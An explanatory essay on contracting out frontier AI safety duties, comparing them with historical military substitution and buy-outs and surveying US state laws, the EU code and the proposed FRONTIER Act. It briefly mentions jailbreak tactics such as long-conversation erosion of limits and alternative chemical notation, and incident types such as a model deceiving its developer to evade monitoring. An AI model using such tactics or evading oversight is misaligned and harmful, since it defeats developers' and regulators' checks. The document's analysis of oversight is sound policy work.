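# Contracting out mandated AI safety duties: who may do the work, who answers for it, and whether the duty still deters and verifies

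## What does it mean to hand a safety duty to someone else?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California and New York have placed safety duties on these companies, which are legal obligations to reduce or reveal risk, for example by testing a model or reporting a serious incident. These duties concern very large harms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set such duties nationwide, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers hire testing firms, security consultants and auditors to do some of the resulting work, and some of the new rules require them to.

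Suppose a law requires a developer to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. For biological weapons, the developer must find out whether the model could guide a person with little training through making a pathogen. It employs few biologists, so it hires a testing firm. The firm gets access to the model for a week, asks it several hundred questions, has specialists grade the answers, and reports that the model gives little help beyond what textbooks offer. The developer then releases the model. A week is realistic. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

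Whether the developer has met its legal duty depends on the terms of the law and on what the firm was hired to do.

### Four arrangements

Delegation means having another party perform a duty, whether or not that party also takes on responsibility for it. Discharging a duty means satisfying it, so the developer owes nothing more under it. The biological test could fit any of four arrangements, which differ in what discharges the duty and who answers for a failure.

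In a *buy-out*, the developer discharges the duty by paying money, and nobody has to test the model. In the history of military service, this is called commutation. A fine is legally different, because a developer that pays one has broken a rule and may still have to run the test. In practice, though, a small fine can work like a price. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and calls that high enough to discourage companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business.

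In a *substitution*, the testing firm takes over the duty. Once the regulator accepts the firm, the developer no longer has that duty, and the firm is responsible if it misses a dangerous capability.

The developer may instead hire the firm as a *contractor* and stay answerable for the result. If the firm tests carelessly, the developer is in breach, just as it would be if its own staff had done so. This is retained responsibility, and one form of it in tort law is the non-delegable duty. The proposed FRONTIER Act applies such a rule to the licensed bodies that would verify developers' safety practices. A verifier may subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, but it "remains fully responsible" for the whole. For that part of the work, the subcontractor must also meet every obligation that applies to the verifier.

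Finally, the developer may run the biological tests itself and hire the firm as an *outside checker* to find out whether the developer ran them properly.

An outside check differs in kind from the other arrangements because the developer hires the checker for its independence. A contractor that simply takes over some of the developer's work can be a subsidiary, or a consultancy whose staff sit in the developer's offices and take its instructions. But a subsidiary that checked its parent's tests would be useless as a checker, however skilled its staff. So a developer can always use its own employees to meet a testing duty, if they are good enough, but never to meet a duty of outside checking. Hiring a checker also doesn't relieve the developer of the tests, since without them there is nothing to check.

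The industry's vocabulary keeps most of this distinction. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, sorts outsiders' work into three functions in *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). In "confirmation", an outsider examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In "robustness" work, an outsider tests the same safety claims with its own methods. In "supplementation", an outsider adds expertise or staff to the developer's internal assessment, which makes it a contractor. The same firm can do any of these, and its report may look much the same in each case. If the developer in the example ran no biological tests of its own, the firm's week of questions was the developer's testing, and nobody has checked it. A reader who sees only "third-party evaluation" in a safety report can't tell whether the outsider did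 the developer's testing or checked it.

Checkers also differ in how much evidence they gather themselves. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes generating facts, as a tester does by probing a model, from analysing evidence the developer supplies. He suspects that outsiders should generate only a fairly small part of the facts a risk analysis needs, and that the company should report the rest. If he is right, even a good outside check will depend largely on what the developer chose to measure and record.

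### Six duties, and how much of each an outsider can do

The new laws and bills require different combinations of a written risk framework, model testing, safeguards, security for model weights, incident reporting and an outside audit.

A **risk framework** is a document in which the developer sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. Under California's SB 53, it also covers how the developer protects unreleased models and responds to safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A consultant could draft most of the framework, but some parts need inside knowledge. For example, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for each developer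 to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. That estimate depends on confidential training plans. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it, and only the people who decide whether to release a model can comply with it.

**Model testing.** Without the developer's help, a firm can test only the product on sale. According to Charnock and colleagues, this is a poor test because the product's guardrails hide what the model could do without them, query limits may leave too little data for sound statistics, and any danger the firm finds has already reached the public. The developer can offer testers different levels of access. *Black-box* access lets them query an unreleased model and read its answers, ideally including a version without trained refusals. *Grey-box*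 access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access is full access, including the ability to train the model further and see what abilities emerge. Testers also need the results of the developer's own tests, and time to repair and rerun theirs. The developer controls all of this. Some tests also happen during training. The European Commission code calls for lighter evaluations at set points in a model's development. An outsider could design these, but the developer has to run them or give someone else access to the training process.

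**Safeguards** are the measures that stop a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse requests or placing a filter in front of it. Outsiders are well suited to attacking them. The Frontier Model Forum describes testers who wear down a model's limits over a long conversation or ask for a forbidden chemical in an alternative notation, and reports that such work often shows that safety training changed a model only superficially. A vendor might even build a better filter. But the developer controls the model, so the tester cannot retrain it, install the filter or hold back the release.

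**Security of model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Specialist firms can try to break in and report how they did it, but the developer decides which employees can reach the weights and whether to pay to close the gaps. This duty also conflicts with the testing duty, because every tester with deep access is another route for leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that even word probabilities can let a tester work out details of a model's size and design. They think technical and legal precautions can probably contain the risk, such as access through a controlled interface, accounts that expire automatically and document rooms on the developer's premises. Someone at the developer has to run those precautions, so contracting out the testing creates new work inside the company.

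**Incident reporting.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Members of the public could also send in reports, and an outside researcher might well notice misuse of a model before the developer does. But deception inside a laboratory leaves traces in logs that outsiders do not see. A contractor could monitor those logs, but the 72 hours would still run from when the developer itself knew enough. A contractor that was slow to pass on what it found could therefore delay the report, unless the law treated the contractor's knowledge as the developer's.

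**Audit.** Here, by contrast, the developer's duty is to submit to an outsider by opening its records, systems and staff to inspection. An auditor may ask whether the developer follows its framework or whether the framework is good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill gives these questions to two different kinds of outside body. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust, and hold that the two highest of their four grades are not yet feasible. Only at the highest grade could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

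Outsiders can bring a great deal of skill and judgement to all six duties, but they cannot make the decisions that the framework, the safeguards and the security of the weights depend on. They can test or audit only as deeply as the developer allows.

### Why use outsiders at all

The most obvious reason to contract out a safety duty is skill. Few AI companies employ people who have handled dangerous pathogens or planned a cyberattack on a power grid, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a developer may be able to obtain it lawfully only through others. Hiring outsiders also spares a developer from keeping a large permanent team for every possible risk. A testing firm with several clients can reuse its methods and compare its findings across them. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders who work with several companies can spot patterns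 that no single company would notice and can spread good practice among them.

They also value a fresh view. People who have worked together on a model for months may stop voicing doubts about it, and an outsider has less reason to hold back. They say government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems in models before release, which developers then fixed. The prospect of outside review may also lead a developer to invest in safeguards earlier.

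The last reason, and the most important for the law, is that a developer cannot credibly do some kinds of work on itself, however honest and able its staff. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to sell also earns money from selling it, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. A regulator therefore learns less from a favourable result by the developer's own team than from the same result by someone with no stake in the outcome. The Forum is less strict and accepts that people inside the company could also do open-ended assessment, provided they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests. Their assessments may well be good, but a regulator would still have to take the company's word that the assessors are independent.

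Outsiders still do not replace the developer's own work. The Frontier Model Forum agrees, saying that internal teams know their systems far better and that few outside organisations can yet do the job well. Independence does not solve the measurement problem either. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The testing firm in the example could be expert, honest and wholly independent, and its questions could still fail to show what a determined novice would manage with the model's help.

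### Deterrence and verification

A safety duty serves two purposes, deterrence and verification. It deters carelessness if being careless would leave the developer worse off than being careful. It allows verification if someone other than the developer can find out whether the developer performed the duty. Delegation affects deterrence and verification separately, so there is no single answer to whether a developer may hire someone else to perform the duty.

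Deterrence has a simple form. Let *C* be the cost of doing the work properly, *S* the sanction for failing to do it, and *p* the chance that the sanction follows a failure. A developer that looks only at money will do the work when

*C* < *p* × *S*.

Suppose that proper biological testing costs $10 million and that a developer goes without it for a year. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so the penalty, *S*, could reach $365 million. If the chance of being caught is 2 per cent, the expected penalty is $7.3 million, and skipping the tests is cheaper. If an outside auditor raised that chance to 50 per cent, the expected penalty would be about $180 million. (The cost and the percentages are invented, but the daily maximum comes from the bill.) The auditor here verifies compliance and, by making detection more likely, also strengthens deterrence.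 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California's law may be enforceable only in fairly egregious cases.

An arrangement can also improve verification while weakening deterrence. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports on proposals, promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, to give companies some legal immunity if they can prove to a voluntary outside panel that they meet safety standards. Verification would improve because outsiders would see more. But the immunity reduces *S* for every company that holds a certificate. Supporters can fairly reply that a company must take care to earn and keep the certificate, though this applies only to what the panel measures. A certified company has less to lose from dangers the panel failed to look for, and so has less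 reason to guard against them.

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the law keeps the developer fully liable for any harm its model does, and the developer divides its testing among five contractors, each bound to secrecy and each seeing only one part. The developer still has a strong reason to choose them well, because it will pay if they fail. But nobody outside the company can tell, before release, whether the tests as a whole were adequate. This kind of liability deters through the fear of paying later, and that fear is limited for the worst harms because the developer could not pay for them in full. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power in this respect, since an accident in either industry could do more damage than the whole industry could compensate.

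## What happened when compulsory service could be bought off or done by a substitute?

Classical Athens, medieval England, nineteenth-century France and the United States during its Civil War all let people pay or hire a substitute instead of performing a military or naval duty themselves. Their rules differed on whether the payment ended the duty and on who was responsible if the substitute deserted.

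### Athens: leasing out a warship

Athens relied on the *trierarchy* to run its fleet. Each year the city assigned a warship, or trireme, to a rich citizen, who had to fit it out and command it at sea. The city was supposed to provide the ship, its equipment and its crew, but some trierarchs bought better gear and hired better rowers with their own money. The office could cost as much as a talent (6,000 drachmae) a year, and two men often shared a ship. Some who did not want to sail leased the whole job to a contractor.

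The best-known attack on this practice is Demosthenes' *On the Trierarchic Crown*, a speech from about 359 BC (in A. T. Murray's translation, 1939). Athens had promised a crown to the first trierarch to get his ship ready and threatened to arrest anyone who failed to bring his ship to the pier by the end of the month. The speaker claims the crown and says his rivals hired the man who would take their trierarchy on the lowest terms. He says that when their ship was late, they blamed that man but still asked for a share of the prize.

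The speaker's more serious complaint is that hired captains, once out of harbour, plundered whomever they met and kept the profits. Their victims seized Athenians in reprisal, until citizens could not travel abroad without a herald's truce. The pier deadline gave the city a good check on whether a ship was ready, but the city had no comparable check on a captain's conduct hundreds of miles away. Neither the contractor nor the trierarch who stayed at home paid for the damage.

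Leasing did not always protect the trierarch, though. After Alexander of Pherae, a ruler in Thessaly, defeated the Athenian fleet at Peparethus in 361 BC, the Athenians held the trierarchs who had leased out their ships chiefly responsible. They voted by show of hands that these men had betrayed their ships and deserted their post, and sent them to prison, in effect applying retained responsibility.

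But Athens prosecuted trierarchs who had leased out their duty only after losing a battle at Peparethus. The speaker protests that the time for anger is while the ships are still safe, and that some of the advocates who had denounced those trierarchs were now asking the city to crown men who had done the same. He adds that a sailor who deserted with his thirty drachmae went to prison, while a trierarch who stayed ashore made thirty minae, a hundred times as much, and usually kept it. The speaker wanted the crown for himself, so he probably exaggerates how bad the hired captains were. His account of the prosecutions is easier to believe, because his audience would have remembered them.

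### England: paying the king instead of riding with him

After the Norman Conquest, the king's chief tenants held their land in return for supplying him with knights, by custom for about forty days a year. *Scutage*, from the Latin for "shield", was money they paid instead. Some tenants could only pay, because they owed just a fraction of a knight's service. As families divided their estates, people came to hold half or a tenth of a knight's fee, the unit of land that owed one knight.

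Kings also had reason to prefer money, because forty days was too short for a campaign in southern France and mercenaries stayed for as long as the king paid them. Henry II took two marks from each fee towards his Toulouse expedition of 1159 and spent heavily on hired troops. The payment discharged the tenant completely. If the mercenaries fought badly, the king bore the consequences, since he had chosen them. The Exchequer only needed to know how many fees each tenant held and whether the money had come in, and in 1166 Henry made his tenants report their number of fees in writing.

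Scutage worked well for a king who wanted to raise an army, but a king could also demand the money for its own sake. King John levied scutage eleven times in seventeen years and raised the rate. In Magna Carta (1215), his barons made him promise to levy none without the "common counsel" of the kingdom. Scutage had begun as a substitute for service but had become a disputed tax, and it fell out of use in the fourteenth century.

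### The United States: the $300 fee and the hired substitute

Congress passed the Enrollment Act in March 1863, when the Union army was running short of volunteers. Federal officers listed male citizens of military age, along with immigrants who had applied for citizenship. Each district received a quota and some time to fill it with volunteers. If it fell short, officers drew names by lot. A man whose name was drawn went before a board, which could excuse him for poor health or because his family depended on him. If the board held him to service, he could go himself, supply an acceptable substitute, or pay a commutation fee of $300, roughly a year's wages for a labourer.

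Paying $300 or supplying a substitute discharged a drafted man from that draft. He did not have to show that his money had produced a soldier, and if his substitute deserted the following week, the army could pursue only the substitute.

There were four drafts before the war ended. By the count of the Provost Marshal General, the officer who ran them, they produced roughly these numbers:

| Outcome | Men |
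|---|---|
| Names drawn | 777,000 |
| Never reported | 161,000 |
| Excused, or released because the district had met its quota | 409,000 |
| Paid the commutation fee | 87,000 |
| Supplied a substitute | 74,000 |
| Served in person | 46,000 |

About a fifth of the men drawn failed to appear. Mises Wire, an opinion outlet, attributes the same figure to the economist Timothy Perri. Of the 207,000 men the boards held to service, fewer than one in four served in person. Conscripts made up only 2 per cent of everyone who served, according to *The Economics of US Civil War* (2008).

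Perri (2006), in *The Economics of US Civil War Conscription*, argues that the federal government, which had little power to tax, used the draft to push the cost of recruiting onto states and towns rather than to make the drawn men fight. A town that wanted to spare its own men could raise money and pay volunteers to fill the quota. On this account, the threat of the draft mattered more than the draft itself, so the small number of conscripts does not mean the policy failed and is what one would expect if the threat worked.

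The system also created a market in men, and fraud followed. Bounties from federal, state and local governments could together reach $1,000, at a time when a private earned $13 a month. A *bounty jumper* enlisted, collected the money, deserted, and enlisted again elsewhere under another name. Recruiters could examine a man's body and teeth but had no reliable way to find out whether he had done this before. The Union army recorded about 200,000 desertions during the war. No one knows how many were by jumpers or substitutes, but men had a clear incentive to desert because much of the money was paid for joining rather than staying.

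The fee caused more anger than the substitutes did. In July 1863, two days after officials drew the first names in New York City, a crowd attacked the draft office. Over four days of rioting, white mobs hunted and killed Black residents, whom they blamed for the war. More than a hundred people died. One of the rioters' several grievances was that rich men could avoid service by paying $300, which labourers could not afford.

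The records support that complaint less than one would expect. Anbinder (2006), in *Which Poor Man's Fight?*, looked for men from Five Points, New York's most notorious slum, whom the draft had forced into the army, and found only one, a labourer named Hugh Boyle. An older study by Eugene Murdock, cited in *The Economics of US Civil War*, found no discernible difference in commutation rates between rich and poor counties in New York State. Towns, employers and local insurance clubs paid the fee for many poor men, and after the riots New York's government provided money to find substitutes for drafted men. The system was less unequal in practice than in principle, partly because the outcry led others to pay.

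Congress turned against commutation for a different reason: it brought in money when the army needed men. In February 1864 Congress limited the protection that a payment bought, and in July it abolished commutation for everyone except religious objectors. Substitution continued, but substitutes became more expensive, because nobody had had reason to pay much more than $300 for one while the fee existed. The repeal removed the option that poor men resented, but it also put substitutes further out of their reach.

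The Confederate Congress ended the hiring of substitutes in late 1863, and in January 1864 it ordered men who had already hired one to report for duty themselves. Drafted men had typically paid substitutes between $800 and $1,500, according to a historical note on FromThePage, a site where volunteers transcribe archives. Historians estimate that between 50,000 and 150,000 substitutes served.

### France: answering for your replacement

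France tried more versions than anyone else. Its conscription law of 1798 made every man of the right age face selection and banned substitutes as incompatible with equality. The government allowed them for older conscripts in April 1799 and banned them again in June. Napoleon brought them back for good in March 1800. *Every Frenchman is a Soldier* (Callister, 2026) describes his reasoning as partly practical, since Pierre Daru, one of his advisers, warned that if substitutes were illegal, rich families would bribe their way out of service. Napoleon also defended the practice on principle, telling his Council of State in 1802 that where people live with unequal fortunes "it is essential to allow the rich to buy substitutes".

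A conscript who wanted a substitute had to find a man of good physique and character and pay the state an indemnity. Poorer men hired substitutes too. Callister found that the forty-three men replaced in the Vendée in 1807 included fifteen labourers and three servants, as well as seven proprietors or professionals. Some parents sold almost everything they owned to keep a son at home.

After Napoleon's fall, a law of 1818 set up the arrangement closest to retained responsibility. The army took volunteers first, then filled the remaining places by lot with conscripts who served for six years. A man conscripted by lot could sign a civil contract with a replacement, normally under thirty, but remained answerable for him for one year. If the replacement deserted, the man he had replaced took his place at once (Welman 2020, *Les Français et la loi Niel*).

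This gave the buyer a reason to consider whether a replacement was likely to desert, and not only his price. But the rule did not cover drunkenness or incompetence, and it lapsed after the first of the six years. The buyer might also be unable to judge the man. In Belgium, which had a similar system, a document of La Chambre, the lower house of parliament, from the 1870s contains a complaint about men who joined with false certificates of good character and deserted within weeks, by prior arrangement with the replacement agents. The families then had to supply someone else. Making the buyer answerable got the army its soldier, but the cheated families bore the loss, and the agents who had arranged the fraud could go on to the next customer.

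By then agents handled much of the trade. French companies matched replacements with families, offered payment by instalments and competed on price, and the largest had people in Paris to defend their business. Some customers stayed in debt for life. The state monitored the companies through its prefects and tightened the rules when it was expanding the army. Rouanet and Piano (2020) argue in *Filling the ranks* that it did so to limit the increase in fraud and the decline in soldiers' quality that rising prices brought.

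Napoleon III disliked the trade in substitutes, which he had compared to slave trading in 1843 while writing from prison. In 1855 he ended substitution, except between relatives, and let conscripts pay the state to avoid service instead. The war minister set the fee each year, and an army fund used the money to persuade serving soldiers to stay, with a bonus of 1,000 francs for seven more years. Once a conscript had paid, he had no further responsibility and no longer had to worry about dishonest agents.

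The French buy-out was less popular than one might think, because the state wanted the whole sum within ten days of the close of the draft board's session, while the companies had given credit. A worse problem for the army, Welman reports, was that the number of soldiers who re-enlisted never reached the number of conscripts who had bought themselves out. France collected the money but ended up with a smaller and older army. Its buy-out failed in the same way as the American fee, even though the law had set aside the proceeds for replacing the men who paid.

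A law of 1868 abolished the state buy-out and restored private replacement. In 1870 and 1871 Prussia and its allies defeated France with a much larger body of trained men. CDEC (2017), the French army's doctrine centre, describes the debate that followed. Some politicians argued for universal service because all citizens were equal before the "blood tax", but the majority wanted something close to the German system, at least as much because of Germany's success as for the sake of equality. Lecomte likewise gives most weight to the tension with Germany. The law of 27 July 1872 abolished replacement but kept a privilege for educated young men, who could serve for one year instead of as many as five if they paid for their own equipment.

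### The four systems compared

| | What the state received | Who answered if the substitute failed | How the state checked performance | Why the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Athens** (leased trierarchy) | A ship under a hired captain | The trierarch, but mainly after a defeat | A deadline and trial in harbour; little at sea | The cost became too great for single citizens, and the trierarchy lapsed by the end of the fourth century BC |
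| **England** (scutage) | Money, often for mercenaries | The Crown | The Exchequer counted fees and payments | It became a disputed tax and fell out of use |
| **United States** (1863–65) | $300 or a man | Only the substitute himself | An examination on entry | Congress wanted men instead of fees; substitution ended with the war |
| **France** (replacement) | A man | The replaced conscript, for one year under the 1818 law | An examination on entry, and prefects who supervised the market | Defeat by Prussia in 1870–71 |
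| **France** (buy-out, 1855–68) | Money for re-enlistment bonuses | The state | The state counted payments and re-enlistments | Too few soldiers re-enlisted, and the public disliked it |

The state could easily check the English and French buy-outs because it was counting money, but records of who had paid did not show whether the army was any stronger. With substitution, the state could inspect the man himself, though on the day he joined it could judge his health much more easily than whether he intended to desert. Only in Athens and under the French replacement system could the person who originally owed the service still be penalized. Athens punished heavily but rarely, while France imposed a modest, automatic consequence that lasted for a year. The French rule seems the better design, because a conscript knew beforehand what would happen if his replacement deserted, and the consequence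 did not depend on a lost battle.

### Should anyone be able to buy their way out?

Economists generally defend buying out because service then falls to the people who lose least by it. To use invented figures, suppose the draft picks a lawyer who would need $2,000 to serve willingly, while a farmhand would do it for $500. If the lawyer pays the farmhand $1,000 to take his place, both are better off, the army still has one soldier, and the cost of filling the place drops by $1,500. In theory the army ends up with roughly the same people as if it had relied on volunteers, but the lawyer pays the extra wage instead of the taxpayer.

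A fee paid to the state works only if the state can turn it back into soldiers. If *N* men each pay a fee *F*, and it takes *R* to recruit one equally good soldier, the money will buy

*N* × *F* / *R* soldiers.

If the fee is $300 and recruiting a replacement costs $500, 1,000 fees pay for only 600 recruits. The American fee raised about $26 million, but it was fixed by law while the price of a recruit kept rising. In France the minister could adjust both the fee and the bonus, but too few soldiers stayed. A state can avoid a shortfall by setting the fee at the full cost of a replacement and spending the money on recruiting one, but it has to know that cost and be willing to charge it.

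*The Economics of US Civil War* finds that commutation, or paying a fee instead of serving, could have been efficient but that the government used it inefficiently. It also finds that substitution wastes resources when substitutes are hard to find. Mulligan (2015), in *In-Kind Taxes, Behavior, and Comparative Advantage*, holds that commutation fees improve efficiency only in specific situations, such as when people differ greatly in how much they would lose by serving. He also points out that drafts do not select people entirely at random, because people act to avoid them. If those with the most to lose have already avoided the draft, a fee improves efficiency less.

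The state still has to pay to run a draft when men can buy their way out. It has to list everyone, hold the draw and hear excuses, and if it allows substitutes, it has to examine a second man. Mulligan and Shleifer, in *Conscription as Regulation*, treat this fixed cost as a main reason some countries never introduce a draft. They find that, among countries with armies of the same relative size, a draft is more likely in those with larger populations and in those with legal systems of French origin, where they think administration costs less. That may help explain why France could police a national market in replacements for so long.

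The civic objection is that some duties should not be for sale even when both sides gain. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762, book 3, chapter 15) that a state is already close to ruin once its citizens would rather serve with their money than in person. In a truly free country, he wrote, people would sooner pay to do their duties themselves than pay to escape them. Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), includes exemption from military service among the things money should not buy, and uses the Enrollment Act as his example. He thinks it was wrong to turn a burden that citizens share into a private deal, whatever the price.

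Neither man's argument depends on the substitute being a bad soldier, so evidence of efficiency can't refute it. Napoleon replied that a society that accepts unequal fortunes has no reason to insist on equality in military service alone. His reply is weaker than it sounds, because most societies that let people buy a bigger house do not let them buy a vote or a lighter prison sentence. It leaves open whether military service is something people should be able to buy their way out of.

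Another version of the objection concerns consequences. The National Interest's *Buying Our Way Out of Conscription* discusses the journalist Thomas Ricks's argument that the all-volunteer army has made it too easy for the United States to go to war. Ricks says that one per cent of the nation carried almost all the burden in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that everyone else could ignore it. On this view, a person who pays to avoid a duty also stops thinking about it. This version applies to companies much better than Rousseau's does, because a corporation has no civic virtue to lose, but its executives can stop following a problem once they have paid someone else to deal with it.

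### Where the comparison breaks down

An army that needs 100,000 infantrymen can use any who are fit and stay, so both buy-outs and substitutes could in principle supply them. A safety duty, however, applies to a particular model that a particular company has built. The people who trained the model know what data went into it, which tests they dropped and what odd behaviour they saw along the way, while a hired firm starts without this knowledge.

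The conscript who paid $300 to avoid service had not started the war. His payment did not change the danger, but it passed his share of dealing with it to others. An AI developer creates the danger it has to test for and changes it with each new version, so a payment in place of the safety work leaves the developer in control of a risk that nobody has measured.

The trierarchy is a closer parallel to AI safety duties than the drafts are, because running a warship took judgement as well as labour. A professional captain may well have handled one better than a rich amateur. But the contractor could find out everything the trierarch knew about the ship by taking it to sea. A testing firm can learn about an unreleased model by using it only if the developer allows it.

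## Which AI safety duties involve a hired third party under current and proposed law?

Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an outside checker, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose whether they used outsiders. The European Union expects outside testing of the riskiest models but allows exceptions. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would require the largest companies to hire two kinds of checker.

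How much a developer can hand over also depends on whether it may choose the outsider and whether hiring one satisfies the duty.

### California and New York: disclosure without a duty to hire

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments.

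Neither provision requires the developer to hire anyone. A company could comply by stating that it relies on its own staff and then reporting that no outsider took part, though this might look bad beside a competitor's report. If it does hire an evaluator, it may choose anyone, because the statute sets no standard for skill or independence. Hiring one does not reduce the company's other duties.

SB 53 can make a voluntary hire compulsory, though, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises that an outside firm will test every major model, the developer breaks the law by releasing one without that test. The developer can change the framework first, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The compliance requirement therefore gives developers some reason to keep their promises about outside firms vague.

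New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leads to the same answers because, after amendments in 2026, it closely follows the Californian law. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law in each of the three states, and that people who suffer harm cannot sue under it.

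### Illinois: a compulsory annual audit

Advocates failed to get outside audits into the two earlier laws but succeeded in Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Act requires a large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. The developer chooses the auditor from among those that qualify as independent. The Act also regulates the auditor's access to the company, the contents of the audit report, and how the developer keeps and publishes the results.

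Hiring an auditor satisfies only the duty to be audited. The developer must still write and follow its framework, which has to cover risks from models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that large developers must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators, as in California. Illinois therefore lets a developer decide whether to have an outside firm test its models, but requires it to have an outside firm audit its compliance.

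A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed the framework it wrote, even if that framework is weak. Suppose the framework promises to test whether a model helps with making pathogens, using a questionnaire that most specialists consider too easy. If the auditor finds that the developer gave the model the questionnaire, recorded the score and acted on it as promised, the auditor would have to report compliance on that point.

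Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duties on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits in January 2028. MultiState points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build up an auditing profession that barely exists. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law imposes civil penalties, with a separate amount for subsequent violations.

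The Illinois law will probably have a national effect. Developers offer the same models throughout the country, and a company that has its compliance audited for Illinois has little reason to follow a different framework elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states together have set a de facto national standard.

### California's rules for the auditors themselves

Two further California measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, address who may check AI developers but do not require developers to be checked. AB 1405 provides for the registration of AI auditors. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), state-recognized private bodies that verify developers' safety practices. An executive order of 18 September 2026 brought the deadlines forward.

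Neither measure requires a developer to hire a third party. A developer that wants an audit can choose one of the recognised bodies, and may do so partly because the audit could affect its liability if something goes wrong. But an audit does not excuse the developer from any duty in SB 53.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026, it published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These are proposals to the legislature and are not yet binding.

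### The FRONTIER Act: an auditor for large developers, a verifier for the largest

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would sort developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Whom it must hire |
|---|---|---|
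| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A compliance auditor, every year |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | The compliance auditor, and a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months |

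Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards these totals. The sponsors wanted to exempt small companies, and one of them, Scott Franklin, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

But a company must exceed both amounts to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on a model, used it only for its own research and earned $40 million would need no auditor or verifier, even though the bill elsewhere treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would administer the Act, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

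A large developer chooses its own compliance auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor must show competence in frontier model safety, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also list the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain its methods, and have the lead auditor sign the report.

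The developer must give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the government.

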